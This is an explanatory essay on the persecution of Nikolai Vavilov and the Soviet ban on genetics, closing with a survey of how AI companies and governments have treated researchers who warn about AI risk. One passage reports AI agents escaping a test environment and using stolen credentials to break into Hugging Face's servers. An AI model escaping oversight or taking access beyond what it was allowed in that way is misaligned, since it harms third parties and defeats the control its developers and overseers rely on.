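# Nikolai Vavilov's persecution as a warning about silencing AI experts

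## What did Vavilov and Lysenko disagree about, and how did Vavilov come to die in prison?

Nikolai Vavilov (1887–1943) was a Russian botanist and geneticist who led Soviet crop science in the years around 1930. He built the world's largest collection of crop seeds and died, starving and ill, in a Soviet prison. His opponent, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko (1898–1976), rejected genetics. Lysenko rose under Joseph Stalin to the post Vavilov had once held, and in August 1948, five years after Vavilov's death, the state banned genetics. The case is relevant to a newer worry that governments or AI companies may silence researchers who contradict them about the risk that advanced AI systems cause severe harm or escape human control.

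### Vavilov's work

Vavilov came from a well-off Moscow merchant family and trained at the city's agricultural academy. Before the First World War he visited leading biologists in Western Europe, most importantly William Bateson, the Englishman who coined the word "genetics". In 1916 he went to the Pamir mountains of Central Asia to look for cereals with genes for resistance to disease, cold and drought. He kept looking for such plants, and a 2008 review in The New York Review of Books of Peter Pringle's biography, *The Murder of Nikolai Vavilov*, describes his travels in Afghanistan, Abyssinia, the Mediterranean, China, Japan and Latin America.

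Vavilov travelled with a theory that each major crop had a centre of origin, where its varieties were most diverse, and that breeders should look there for useful genes they lacked. He also proposed that related species vary in parallel, so a form found in one could be used to predict a similar form in another. The reviewer calls this idea wrong because plants that look alike need not share genes. But the Russian geneticist Zakharov-Gezekhus (2012), in *Николай Иванович Вавилов*, thinks later comparisons of gene maps have largely confirmed it.

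Nobody disputes the value of Vavilov's seed collection. Counts of its size range from 200,000 to 300,000 samples. During the 1930s his institute sent about five million packets to breeders and research stations, who put 254 new varieties into production.

Vavilov headed the Institute of Plant Industry in Leningrad, which had 13 branches and experiment stations across the country. He also headed the Institute of Genetics of the Academy of Sciences, and from 1929 he was the first president of the Lenin Academy, which oversaw Soviet agricultural research. He sat on the Central Executive Committee, formally the highest state body, though he never joined the Communist Party. In 1930 he complained to a friend that he held 18 posts.

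### Two theories of heredity

Geneticists distinguish a plant's genotype, the genes it received from its parents, from its phenotype, the traits we can observe, which also depend on soil, weather and care. Rich soil makes a wheat plant bigger without improving the genes it passes on through its seed. Genes do change by mutation, but a farmer can't produce the mutations he wants by changing how he treats the plant. Lysenko held the older view, called Lamarckism or the inheritance of acquired traits, that changes an organism undergoes during its lifetime pass to its offspring.

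Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn, and it needs a spell of cold before it will form ears. Lysenko moistened the seed, chilled it and sowed it in spring, a technique he named vernalization. The effect on the plant is real, and researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had studied it before him. He and the geneticists disagreed about what would happen if a farmer saved grain from the treated crop and sowed it the following spring without chilling it. The geneticists held that the new seed would still be winter wheat and need cold, because the treatment had changed the plant's development, not its genes. Lysenko held that the seed would inherit some of the change, so a breeder could "retrain" a winter wheat into a spring one.

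Two plots of land and some time would be enough to test Lysenko's claim about heredity. According to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019), geneticists already knew it was false. But Lysenko's early experiments on temperature and plant development were ordinary physiology for the time, and some Western biologists still held Lamarckian views.

### Why the state preferred Lysenko

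In the late 1920s Stalin forced peasants into collective farms and seized their grain. Food production collapsed, and the famine of 1932–1933 killed about six million people. Officials wanted a remedy in time for the next harvest, and Lysenko, a peasant's son who could not read until he was thirteen, offered one. In the summer of 1929 *Pravda*, the Party newspaper, reported that his father had sown vernalized winter grain in spring and reaped a superb crop. A commission later put the yield at three times the ordinary one.

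That result came from one farm in one year. In November 1929 four specialists in breeding, genetics and plant physiology told the farming newspaper *Sel'skokhoziaistvennaya gazeta* that vernalization was promising but should be tested comprehensively before wide use. In 1931 the authorities ordered its immediate use anyway. By 1935, as Borinskaya and colleagues recount, the method had proved hugely laborious and sometimes harmful, because it lowered the share of seeds that germinated. Lysenko blamed enemies for the failure, and at a congress of collective farmers that year he cast his scientific critics as class enemies. Stalin called out, "Bravo, Comrade Lysenko, bravo!"

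Lysenko also promised new crop varieties in two to three years, while geneticists promised them in four to five. He soon announced successes that were largely fictitious. The shorter promise was the obvious choice for officials under pressure from above, who could always blame saboteurs if it failed.

Vavilov himself had helped Lysenko's career. The man he sent to inspect Lysenko's early work described him as a "fearless and undoubtedly talented" experimenter and extremely egotistical. After visiting Lysenko in Odessa, Vavilov called the work remarkable. He was interested in it because chilling seed, or vernalization, might let breeders try out plants from the world collection in regions that did not suit them. He doubted that vernalization would do much for ordinary farming and privately mocked Lysenko's Lamarckism, but for years he did not attack it in public. After the famine, the commissar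 (minister) for agriculture, Yakov Yakovlev, told Vavilov to give Lysenko full assistance, and he did so in good faith.

The writer Mark Popovsky later reproached Vavilov for supporting Lysenko. Vavilov's son, the physicist Yury Vavilov (2008), calls this unfair in *В долгом поиске* ("Long Search"), a collection of memoirs and archive documents. He says his father thought Lysenko was an able breeder and helped him as he helped everyone. That may be so, but support from the country's leading plant scientist was still valuable to Lysenko.

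By December 1936 Vavilov had lost patience. At a Lenin Academy congress, he jumped up during the argument and asked Lysenko whether he could remake heredity, and Lysenko answered, "Yes, heredity."

### The October 1939 conference

Vavilov and Lysenko argued at length in Moscow from 7 to 14 October 1939, at a conference called by the philosophical journal *Under the Banner of Marxism*. An American quarterly printed the main speeches in English the next summer as *Genetics in the Soviet Union* (Vavilov, Lysenko and Polyakov, 1940).

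Vavilov complained chiefly that the agriculture commissariat was changing the methods of every breeding station to suit Lysenko's belief that cultivation alters heredity. He said "no experimental data whatever" supported the change, and contrasted it with results from abroad. American farmers had sown more than 15 million acres with hybrid maize in 1938 and gained two and a half million tons of grain. Canadian breeders had stopped an epidemic of stem rust with a resistant wheat.

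Vavilov added that young workers at some stations were dropping ordinary crosses and trying to make hybrids by grafting. Lysenko demanded to know who had proposed this, and where. Vavilov replied that it was obviously Lysenko's influence. Lysenko said, "My influence has lasted only a year; yours has lasted more than twenty."

The most technical dispute was over the 3:1 ratio that Gregor Mendel found in peas. Wheat ear colour, for example, might depend on one gene, with a black form that masks a white one. A hybrid carries one copy of each form and passes on either at random. When two hybrids are crossed, their offspring are equally likely to inherit black-black, black-white, white-black or white-white. This gives a 1:2:1 ratio of genotypes and, because black masks white, an average of three black-eared plants for every white-eared one.

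Lysenko accepted 3:1 as an average but denied that it was a law of biology. If it were, he said, people could not control how the offspring of hybrids turn out. He asked for proof that every family of hybrids splits identically, and said that the families in his colleagues' experiments did not. But uneven families did not refute the theory, because it predicts that families will vary by chance. In a family of 20 plants it predicts five white ones on average, and in roughly one family out of five the number will fall below three or above seven.

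Some of Lysenko's criticisms were effective. He read out Vavilov's statement from a few years before that breeders, in the Soviet Union and abroad, worked with hardly any reference to genetics, and contrasted it with Vavilov's present claim that all modern breeding rested on genetics. He asked why stations that had inbred their crops for ten or twenty years could not show one new variety. In January the state had ordered a hardy winter rye for Siberia within two to three years and a winter wheat within three to five, and Lysenko acknowledged that he would be principally responsible if the varieties did not appear. He concluded that the Lenin Academy should keep "almost nothing" of Mendelism.

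Vavilov ended by asking for a second journal beside Lysenko's *Vernalization*, translations of current foreign textbooks, and experiments by both camps. He also asked that farms not adopt any new method until someone had tested it, as the four specialists had advised ten years earlier.

The American editors cited the conference as evidence against the charge that the Soviet government used its authority to cut off scientific disputes. They did not know that three months before Vavilov spoke there, the head of the secret police had asked for permission to arrest him. The police arrested him the summer the translation appeared.

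### From police file to prison hospital

The secret police (the OGPU, later the NKVD) opened a file on Vavilov on 11 March 1930, while they were assembling cases accusing agricultural experts of sabotaging food production. Specialists already in custody named him as a leader of the "Labouring Peasant Party", which never existed. Vavilov, meanwhile, petitioned for the release of 44 arrested scientists. In 1933 or early 1934, two senior OGPU officials sent Stalin an eight-page letter about a counter-revolutionary plot in agriculture, and six of those pages concerned Vavilov.

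Papers that Yury Vavilov found in Stalin's archive show how Nikolai Vavilov lost the presidency of the Lenin Academy in 1935. On 27 March the academy's vice-president and its Party organiser wrote to Stalin that Vavilov always stood up for "wreckers", surrounded himself with foreigners and resented inspections of scientists' work. Stalin underlined passages and had the letter sent round the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee. On 4 June the government demoted Vavilov to vice-president.

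In 1938 Lysenko became president of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences, which made him Vavilov's superior. He installed a new deputy director at the Institute of Plant Industry over Vavilov's protests. A colleague later met the deputy in Moscow, where he was wearing a security officer's uniform. In March 1939 Vavilov told his staff, "We shall burn, but we shall not retreat from our convictions."

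That remark reached the government within three months. In June 1939 Isaak Prezent, the philosopher who supplied Lysenko's ideology, wrote to the head of government, Vyacheslav Molotov, and Lysenko added a written note of agreement. Prezent described Vavilov's talk of going to the stake as an attempt to make it look as if the Soviet Union persecuted science. He warned that Vavilov might turn the coming international genetics congress in Edinburgh into a political demonstration. On 16 July Lavrenty Beria, who ran the NKVD, asked Molotov to approve Vavilov's arrest. The reason he gave was that Vavilov and his "bourgeois school" had organised a campaign to discredit Lysenko.

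Thirteen months later, on 6 August 1940, NKVD officers arrested Vavilov in western Ukraine, far from his institute, and made sure the people around him did not realize he was being arrested. His interrogator, Alexander Khvat, kept him standing for long periods without sleep. Vavilov wrote in a letter to Beria that he had been questioned about 400 times, for some 1,700 hours, and these are the figures usually cited. A prison log lists just over 230 sessions and about 900 hours. By both counts, the average session lasted around four hours, and some lasted twelve or thirteen.

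Khvat got Vavilov to make admissions, but never to confess to spying. By his own account, Vavilov admitted only that his research had been too remote from farming and that he had carried out harmful directives from Yakovlev, the former commissar. He withdrew this partial confession after the trial.

Three military judges tried Vavilov in closed session on 9 July 1941, less than three weeks after Germany invaded. They sat for a few minutes and sentenced him to be shot. The police had already ordered the destruction of his papers, including 92 folders of travel notes and 90 notebooks. A plea for clemency failed on 26 July. In August an official told him that Beria was asking for his life to be spared, and Vavilov offered to write, within six months, a manual on breeding disease-resistant crops.

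As German troops neared Moscow in October, the NKVD moved its prisoners east. The prison in Saratov had no record of a reprieve for Vavilov, so it put him in a cell for the condemned, where he developed scurvy. On 23 June 1942 the authorities commuted his death sentence to twenty years in labour camps, after the NKVD argued that he could do defence work, but he was never given any. Staff moved him to the prison hospital on 24 January 1943, and he died there two days later. The register gives pneumonia as the cause. A prison doctor recalled that he was dying when he arrived and said that treatment two weeks earlier could have saved him. Yury Vavilov and the historian Yakov Rokityansky believe the authorities meant him to die and staged the reprieve as cover. They infer this from how the prison treated him and cite no written order.

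The Supreme Court's military panel quashed Vavilov's conviction on 20 August 1955. Nine people had retracted testimony used as evidence. One of the supposed expert assessors had been working for the secret police, and another admitted signing a report whose author he did not know. The judges also cited a record, dated August 1940, of the questioning of Alexander Muralov, whom the state had shot in 1937. This is weaker evidence than the retractions, because the year may only be a clerical error. The arrest order quotes a Muralov interrogation from the same day in August 1937.

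### Who was responsible?

The Iofe Center's *Vavilov Nikolay Ivanovich*, an entry in a database of victims of Soviet terror, lists the charges as membership of an anti-Soviet organisation, sabotage and espionage. The verdict also found him guilty of treason and does not mention genetics. Lysenko's present-day admirers in Russia conclude from this that the state punished nobody for scientific views. Zakharov-Gezekhus responds by citing the arrest papers, which accuse Vavilov of promoting "hostile theories" and fighting Lysenko's work. Those phrases take up little of a long document that is mostly testimony about plots and foreign contacts. Still, Beria's request of July 1939 is based on the quarrel with Lysenko, and the police wrote it privately for Molotov, so they had no public to persuade.

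Lysenko's part in this is harder to establish. In 1955 he told prosecutors that his differences with Vavilov were purely scientific and not a matter for the courts, and he rejected the sabotage charges one by one. In 1964 the head of the KGB, the NKVD's successor, told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that its archives held no evidence that Lysenko had instigated the arrest. This statement should be treated with caution, partly because Khrushchev was Lysenko's patron. It may also have been accurate about the KGB's own archives but incomplete, since the letter to Molotov later turned up in the State Archive.

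Borinskaya and colleagues write that the letter prompted the arrest. Yury Vavilov thinks that Stalin might not have agreed to the arrest without that letter and other denunciations by Lysenko's followers. Beria's request followed within weeks and contained a similar accusation, which fits these accounts. Yury Vavilov is sure that Beria knew of the letter, but he cites no document to show it.

The letter does not explain the nine years before it. The police had a file on Vavilov before Lysenko had any power, and Vavilov lost the presidency because of a 1935 denunciation by Party officials who objected to his independence and his defence of arrested colleagues. The historian Valery Soyfer held that Stalin was well disposed towards Vavilov for years, and suggested that Vavilov's troubles began in 1935 after he criticised Lysenko. The OGPU letter of 1933 or 1934 counts against that dating, as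 do second-hand recollections of Stalin's rudeness. In one, from November 1939, Stalin asks "citizen Vavilov" whether he means to go on playing with flowers and petals, and leaves him standing while he explains his institute's work.

On this evidence, the police already wanted an accusation against Vavilov when Lysenko put his name to one that could get him killed. Lysenko did not create the case, but the police gave his dispute with Vavilov as their reason. Yury Vavilov writes that Stalin consented to the death sentence. We can only guess why the arrest came thirteen months after Beria asked for it. Rokityansky and Yury Vavilov point to the war: by August 1940 France had fallen, Britain was under threat, and foreign scientists were unlikely to protest much about one missing botanist.

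## How was genetics banned, what did the ban cost, and how did it end?

### Vavilov's colleagues

Vavilov was one of many Soviet plant scientists who died in these years. During the Great Purge of 1936–1938, the state shot 12 of the 52 full members of the Lenin Academy on false charges. In April 1937 Lysenko complained at a meeting that the academy's leaders gave his work too little support. Soon afterwards the state shot the academy's president, Alexander Muralov, and two of his deputies. The purge killed people in every profession, so we can't tell from these numbers how many died for their views on heredity.

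Iohann Eichfeld, a former student of Vavilov who had sided with Lysenko, replaced him as director of the Institute of Plant Industry. At least 10 of the institute's leading researchers were shot or died in prison, another 12 spent years in prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs after Vavilov's arrest. Borinskaya and colleagues, who give these figures, compare them with Nazi Germany, which murdered two biologists and dismissed 39. By that count, this one institute lost more biologists than all of Germany, and the Soviet list is incomplete.

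The authorities also closed the Moscow Institute of Medical Genetics in 1937 and later shot its director, Solomon Levit. Schools and universities still taught genetics until 1948, laboratories worked on it, and biologists kept criticising Lysenko. Harper (2017), in *Human genetics in troubled times and places*, writes that Soviet genetics remained almost non-existent for 25 years after the closure. That may be fair for human genetics, but it is too strong for the field as a whole.

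### The August 1948 session

After the war Lysenko seemed to be in trouble. In December 1945 the leaders of the Academy of Sciences, which ran the country's basic research, objected to his joining their governing board because other scientists thought little of him. Biologists and plant breeders sent many complaints about him to the Central Committee, the Communist Party's leadership body. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, the Party official who supervised science, criticised him too.

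Lysenko turned to Stalin. Kojevnikov, in *President of Stalin's Academy*, thinks Lysenko had almost lost by then and saved himself with a clever move. Party custom did not let a leader complain about criticism from below, so Lysenko complained about Zhdanov, who ranked above him. Borinskaya and colleagues think Lysenko was always going to win. Their evidence is better, because Stalin had written to Lysenko in October 1947 that "the future belongs to Michurin". Lysenko had named his own doctrine after the late fruit breeder Ivan Michurin.

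Stalin had practical reasons as well. A famine after the war had killed about two million people, and Lysenko was promising a wheat with branching ears that would yield 15 tonnes per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded less than one. Stalin had personally given 200 grams of the seed to Lysenko, who knew that earlier attempts to grow branching wheat on farms had failed.

Lysenko prepared the session in secret, and most of his critics were absent. The government had just appointed 35 new members to the Lenin Academy without the usual election. In *Stalin och Lysenko*, the biologist Zhores Medvedev (2003) describes how Lysenko came to the Kremlin late on 27 July to get Stalin's approval for his opening speech. Stalin had edited the draft himself and toned down its talk of "bourgeois" science.

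About 700 people attended the session, which opened on 31 July. Lysenko's speech took up the first day, and on the second he showed the delegates his branching wheat. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics, and even they asked only that both schools be free to continue. One of them, Boris Zavadovskii, pointed out that farms had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye that geneticists had bred. Another, Joseph Rapoport, described chemicals that cause mutations and could speed up breeding. He said biologists were close to understanding what genes were.

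In his closing speech Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had examined and approved his report. Kojevnikov explains the effect by comparing the session to a Party congress, where members could argue before the vote but the losers then had to give up their position for good. Three of the eight recanted immediately and four later. Anton Zhebrak wrote in *Pravda* that, as a Party member, he could not keep views the Central Committee had judged mistaken. He lost his post at Moscow's Timiryazev agricultural academy anyway, and Lysenko took over its genetics department. Only Rapoport refused to recant. The Party expelled him, and he could not return to science for ten years.

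### Dismissals and outward compliance

On 23 August the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought Lysenko's doctrine. Vladimir Strunnikov, who later led an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics, wrote that 127 teachers, 66 of them professors, lost their jobs that autumn. He put the total dismissed, demoted or removed from leadership posts at "several thousands".

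Popular accounts often say, misleadingly, that 3,000 biologists were "dismissed or imprisoned". The number roughly matches Strunnikov's total, but he included people who were only demoted, and he did not mention prison. The arrests at Vavilov's institute came earlier, and after the 1948 session the usual penalty was losing a job.

At least three biologists killed themselves. Others took whatever work they could find. One geneticist ran a state farm and another played the piano for a living, according to *The Weissmanist–Morganist Strongold in Siberia*, a memoir in Science First Hand by an early member of the genetics institute in Novosibirsk.

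Some breeders kept using genetics and gave Lysenko the credit. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a student of Vavilov, had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust. He told the August 1948 session that the work was based on Lysenko's biology. This pretence protected useful research, but it also let Lysenko claim successes that his methods had not produced.

The most prominent person to comply was Vavilov's younger brother Sergei, a physicist who had been president of the Academy of Sciences since 1945. He publicly accepted that Lysenko was right and promised to eliminate "reactionary" biology, but in his diary he wrote, "Everything is so sad and shameful." When the head of the academy's biology division would not repent convincingly, Sergei Vavilov replaced him with the biochemist Aleksandr Oparin, a supporter of Lysenko, rather than Lysenko himself. The Party let him carry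 out the academy's purge internally, and the academy lost fewer people than the universities did.

Physicists later said that Sergei Vavilov had taken the presidency only to keep Lysenko out. Kojevnikov doubts this. He argues that Soviet leaders did not bargain over such appointments, and that the story reflects fears physicists had only after 1948.

In East Germany, the plant geneticist Hans Stubbe found a way to comply and still do honest work. According to Harper, Stubbe agreed that Lysenko was bound to be right and said that the rest of the world only needed more evidence. He then repeated the experiments under careful controls, and the results consistently contradicted Lysenko's claims.

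### What the ban cost

Some of the losses are well documented. Officials withdrew and destroyed biology textbooks, and laboratories lost mutant strains that geneticists needed for their experiments. No new Soviet genetics textbook appeared until 1963. The damage spread to other fields. In 1950, speakers at official meetings on physiology, cytology and microbiology praised Olga Lepeshinskaia, who claimed to have seen cells form from unstructured living matter, and Gevork Bosh'ian, who claimed that viruses turned into bacteria.

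The research that never happened is harder to measure. Harper writes that in the 1930s Soviet scientists were at least 20 years ahead of the West in some techniques for studying human chromosomes. Alexander Serebrovsky proposed controlling insect pests by releasing insects with rearranged chromosomes, so that many of their offspring would die. Nobody in the Soviet Union took this up, though according to *Lysenko and the Screwworm Fly* he had worked out the principles decades before scientists elsewhere developed such pest control. Both losses began before the formal ban.

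Sugar beet gives some idea of what farmers lost. In 1958 geneticists in Novosibirsk began to breed beets with three sets of chromosomes instead of the usual two. The country's main sugar beet institute still condemned the method as anti-Michurinist. By 1961 the geneticists had a strain that yielded 15% more per hectare, and by 1972 nearly all the beet in the Kuban, a major farming region, was derived from it. These figures come from Nikolai Dubinin, the founding director of the Novosibirsk institute, who had reason to stress its successes. But if they are even roughly right, the ban delayed a substantial gain by years.

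### Did Lysenko starve millions?

Lysenko is also often blamed for famines. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Lysenko, Mbeki, and RFK Jr*, Pappas (2024) writes that Lysenko's methods helped prolong and worsen Soviet famines that killed millions of people.

The dates do not fit this well. The famine of 1932–1933 came soon after the order to vernalize and years before Lysenko ran the Lenin Academy. Collectivization and grain seizures were the main causes of the famine, as Pappas partly acknowledges. Vernalization may also have caused some loss of grain, but neither Pappas nor Borinskaya and colleagues estimate how much.

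Pappas also writes that Mao Zedong's China adopted Lysenko's views in an "agricultural constitution", and that this led to the famine of 1959–1961, which killed at least 15 million people. The case for Lysenko's influence is stronger here. Chinese officials told farmers to sow crops much more densely, and Lysenko had wrongly taught that plants of the same species do not compete. They compete for light, water and nutrients, so overcrowding can ruin a crop.

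But the Chinese government had also forced peasants into communes, moved farm workers into steelmaking, and taken grain on the basis of wildly exaggerated harvest reports. Those policies could have caused a famine without Lysenko's ideas. China had officially rehabilitated genetics in 1956, though its geneticists soon suffered persecution again along with other scientists. Lysenko's ideas probably made the harvests worse, but they did not cause all of the deaths.

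### Why physics escaped

Officials planned a similar meeting on physics for March 1949. Some philosophers and university physicists accused leading researchers of "idealism", which in Soviet philosophy meant denying that matter is more fundamental than mind. The organisers had booked a hall and drafted a resolution, but the meeting never took place.

The usual explanation is that the state needed physicists to build an atomic bomb. In the best-known version, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, warned Beria or Stalin that the meeting would disrupt the work. Borinskaya and colleagues also say only the military importance of nuclear research prevented it.

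Kojevnikov found no document that supports the story about Kurchatov. He points out that Kurchatov had not yet built a bomb and so had limited influence. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, five months after the planned meeting. The draft resolution criticised several physicists by name but would not have banned any theory. Kojevnikov thinks it would have changed who held power in the field.

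He credits bureaucratic manoeuvring. When the ministry of higher education first proposed the meeting, Sergei Vavilov added the Academy of Sciences to the plan, so no one could repeat Lysenko's trick of settling the matter without the academy. After the March date passed, the minister suggested 10 May. The head of the Party's propaganda department recommended a postponement but gave no new date. On 9 April the Central Committee's secretariat agreed, and nobody revived the plan.

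Kojevnikov suspects that Sergei Vavilov arranged this, but his evidence is circumstantial. Sergei signed the earlier proposals but not the last one, and he was apparently present when the secretariat decided. Kojevnikov also reports that the critics left people in the bomb project alone, which suggests that working on the bomb did protect them, whether or not Kurchatov intervened.

Cosmology, the study of the universe as a whole, had no such protection. Party philosophers disliked models of an expanding universe with a beginning because they sounded like divine creation. *Cosmology* (Zakharov, 2026) says that the state in effect banned such models. *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism* (Kragh, 2012) finds no ban and no purge, but says that political pressure and self-censorship had much the same result. From 1934 to 1958, Soviet scientists produced no models of the whole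 universe like those Western cosmologists discussed.

### The recovery

Lysenko's position weakened before Stalin died. The historian Ethan Pollock describes harsh criticism of Lysenko inside the Central Committee in Stalin's last years, and in 1952 a botanical journal published an attack on his ideas with Stalin's permission. But after Stalin's death in March 1953, Lysenko promised Khrushchev much bigger harvests and won his support. Pollock thinks this support prolonged Lysenko's power.

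Khrushchev also relaxed censorship and repression, which made it safer to protest. In 1955 three biologists wrote a letter to the Central Committee demanding an end to Lysenko's control of biology, and more than 300 scientists signed it. The signatories included the physicists Lev Landau, Igor Tamm and Vitaly Ginzburg, and leading figures in the nuclear and space programmes. Lysenko lost the presidency of the Lenin Academy the following year but stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser.

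Science First Hand calls Kurchatov the driving force behind this letter, while Borinskaya and colleagues credit the three biologists. The disagreement may come from confusing two letters. According to *Traits*, a memoir about the mathematician A. D. Alexandrov, physicists wrote a separate letter, which Kurchatov handed to Khrushchev.

Physicists could also give geneticists somewhere to work. Lysenko had no authority over atomic energy, and the people who ran it needed to know how radiation affected heredity. After the war they rescued the geneticist Nikolai Timofeeff-Ressovsky, who was close to death in a prison camp, and put him in charge of a radiation laboratory staffed by prisoners. In 1956 and 1957 physics institutes of the Academy of Sciences set up genetics laboratories.

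The academy also founded the Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk in 1957. Its founders put "cytology", the study of cells, first in the name because few officials knew the word, but this did not fool Lysenko's supporters. Leningrad University resumed teaching genetics in the 1950s, well before Moscow (*History of Leningrad Mathematics in the first half of the 20th century*, 2018).

In October 1958 Sergei Sobolev, a mathematician who had worked on the Soviet atomic bomb, openly defended genetics at a national conference, but geneticists were still not safe. *Sobolev of the Euler School* (Kutateladze, 2008) records that in June 1959 Khrushchev praised Lysenko and reprimanded the academy's Siberian leaders for making Dubinin director of the Novosibirsk institute.

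The Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964, and Lysenko lost his protector. The next year Lysenko was removed as director of the Institute of Genetics, which he had run since Vavilov's arrest. Genetics returned to schools and universities, but many of Lysenko's followers kept their jobs. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the August 1948 session, was president of the Lenin Academy from 1965 to 1978. When Medvedev wrote a history of the affair, the authorities confined him in a psychiatric hospital and later forced him into exile. An unwritten ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s.

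## What happens to AI researchers who contradict official positions on risk?

The heaviest known penalties for contradicting an official position on AI risk are dismissal and the threat of losing company shares. Most of the documented cases come from OpenAI, which denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Other researchers have given similar warnings under their own names and kept their jobs.

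### Exit contracts

AI companies pay researchers partly in equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes theirs, over time. Until May 2024 OpenAI used that equity to keep departing staff quiet. Its exit agreement, exposed by the news site Vox (quoted in Willison, 2024), forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

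Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. Fortune (2024) reported that he believed the company was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, and was not ready for it. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, he put nearly $2 million at risk.

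OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him conceding that the provision should never have been in its documents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company wrote to former employees on 23 May to say it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also dropped the clause from its standard exit papers. According to Quartz, the only people OpenAI did not release from non-disparagement were those whose agreements also bound the company not to criticise them.

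In June, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which listed dangers ranging from misinformation to human extinction. All the signatories had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Four still worked at OpenAI, and Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’* shows that all four signed anonymously.

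The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements against staff who raised concerns about risk, to tolerate open criticism, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and outside experts. They also wanted protection for people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

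California now requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but its law still does not protect people who go public. One recent case suggests that former OpenAI employees no longer risk losing their equity if they criticize the company. Jacob Coxon, who had left OpenAI for its rival Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reports that he still owned OpenAI equity at the time. Under the terms of early 2024, he could have lost it.

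Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months, because employees there must stay six months before any of it vests. Anthropic did not take it from him as a punishment.

### Disputed dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. He says he had warned the board about weak security against foreign spies, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI told him he had leaked information by sending a planning document to outside researchers. He says he wanted their comments and had removed anything sensitive. OpenAI said his security warnings were not the reason for his dismissal.

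In January 2026, the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. Her objections concerned a consumer product, not severe harm from advanced AI, so we can learn more from the case about how such disputes go than about AI risk.

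The most prominent dispute began at the end of September 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. That July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

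Korbak says the company told him it objected to how he communicated with METR. He responds in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before the company's short-term interests.

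OpenAI answered on 9 October that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI checked the personal phones of the three researchers it fired. It found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared and why it justified firing them. They set a deadline of 13 November for a reply.

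The two sides may contradict each other less than it seems, because a person can break a rule on handling sensitive information without disclosing any of it. Disappearing messages would prevent an employer from checking, though people also use them for privacy. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that Bloomberg's reporters heard some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If that is right, OpenAI had an ordinary security reason to care. The timing still looks bad for the company, because one of the three had just helped outsiders investigate its worst known safety failure.

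Executives can also ignore a warning without punishing anyone. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives there that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the lawmakers' letter, which cites The New York Times, the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

### Research held back

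Timnit Gebru's exit from Google in 2020 is an earlier and broader case. Gebru co-led a team on the ethics of AI and had co-written a paper on the harms of large language models, such as bias and energy use. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions for staying, and Google told her it accepted her resignation. She says Google fired her, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also calls it a firing. Google's research chief said the paper ignored relevant work and fell short of the company's standard. The paper still came out at an academic conference in March 2021.

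The complaints about OpenAI are less specific. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 and said it had increasingly limited what he could publish. He was not on bad terms with OpenAI; Fortune (2024) reports that Altman commented on drafts of his farewell post. In that post, Brundage accepted that companies need some limits on publication but said OpenAI's had become too much for him. Kokotajlo went further, describing a "chilling effect" on research about AGI risk and the growing influence of the company's communications staff.

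Neither man identified a particular finding that OpenAI had suppressed. A company may withhold a paper because it is embarrassing, would help competitors, or would help criminals. Outsiders can't tell which reason applied without seeing the unpublished drafts.

### Pressure from governments

The clearest case of government retaliation involves a company rather than a researcher. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

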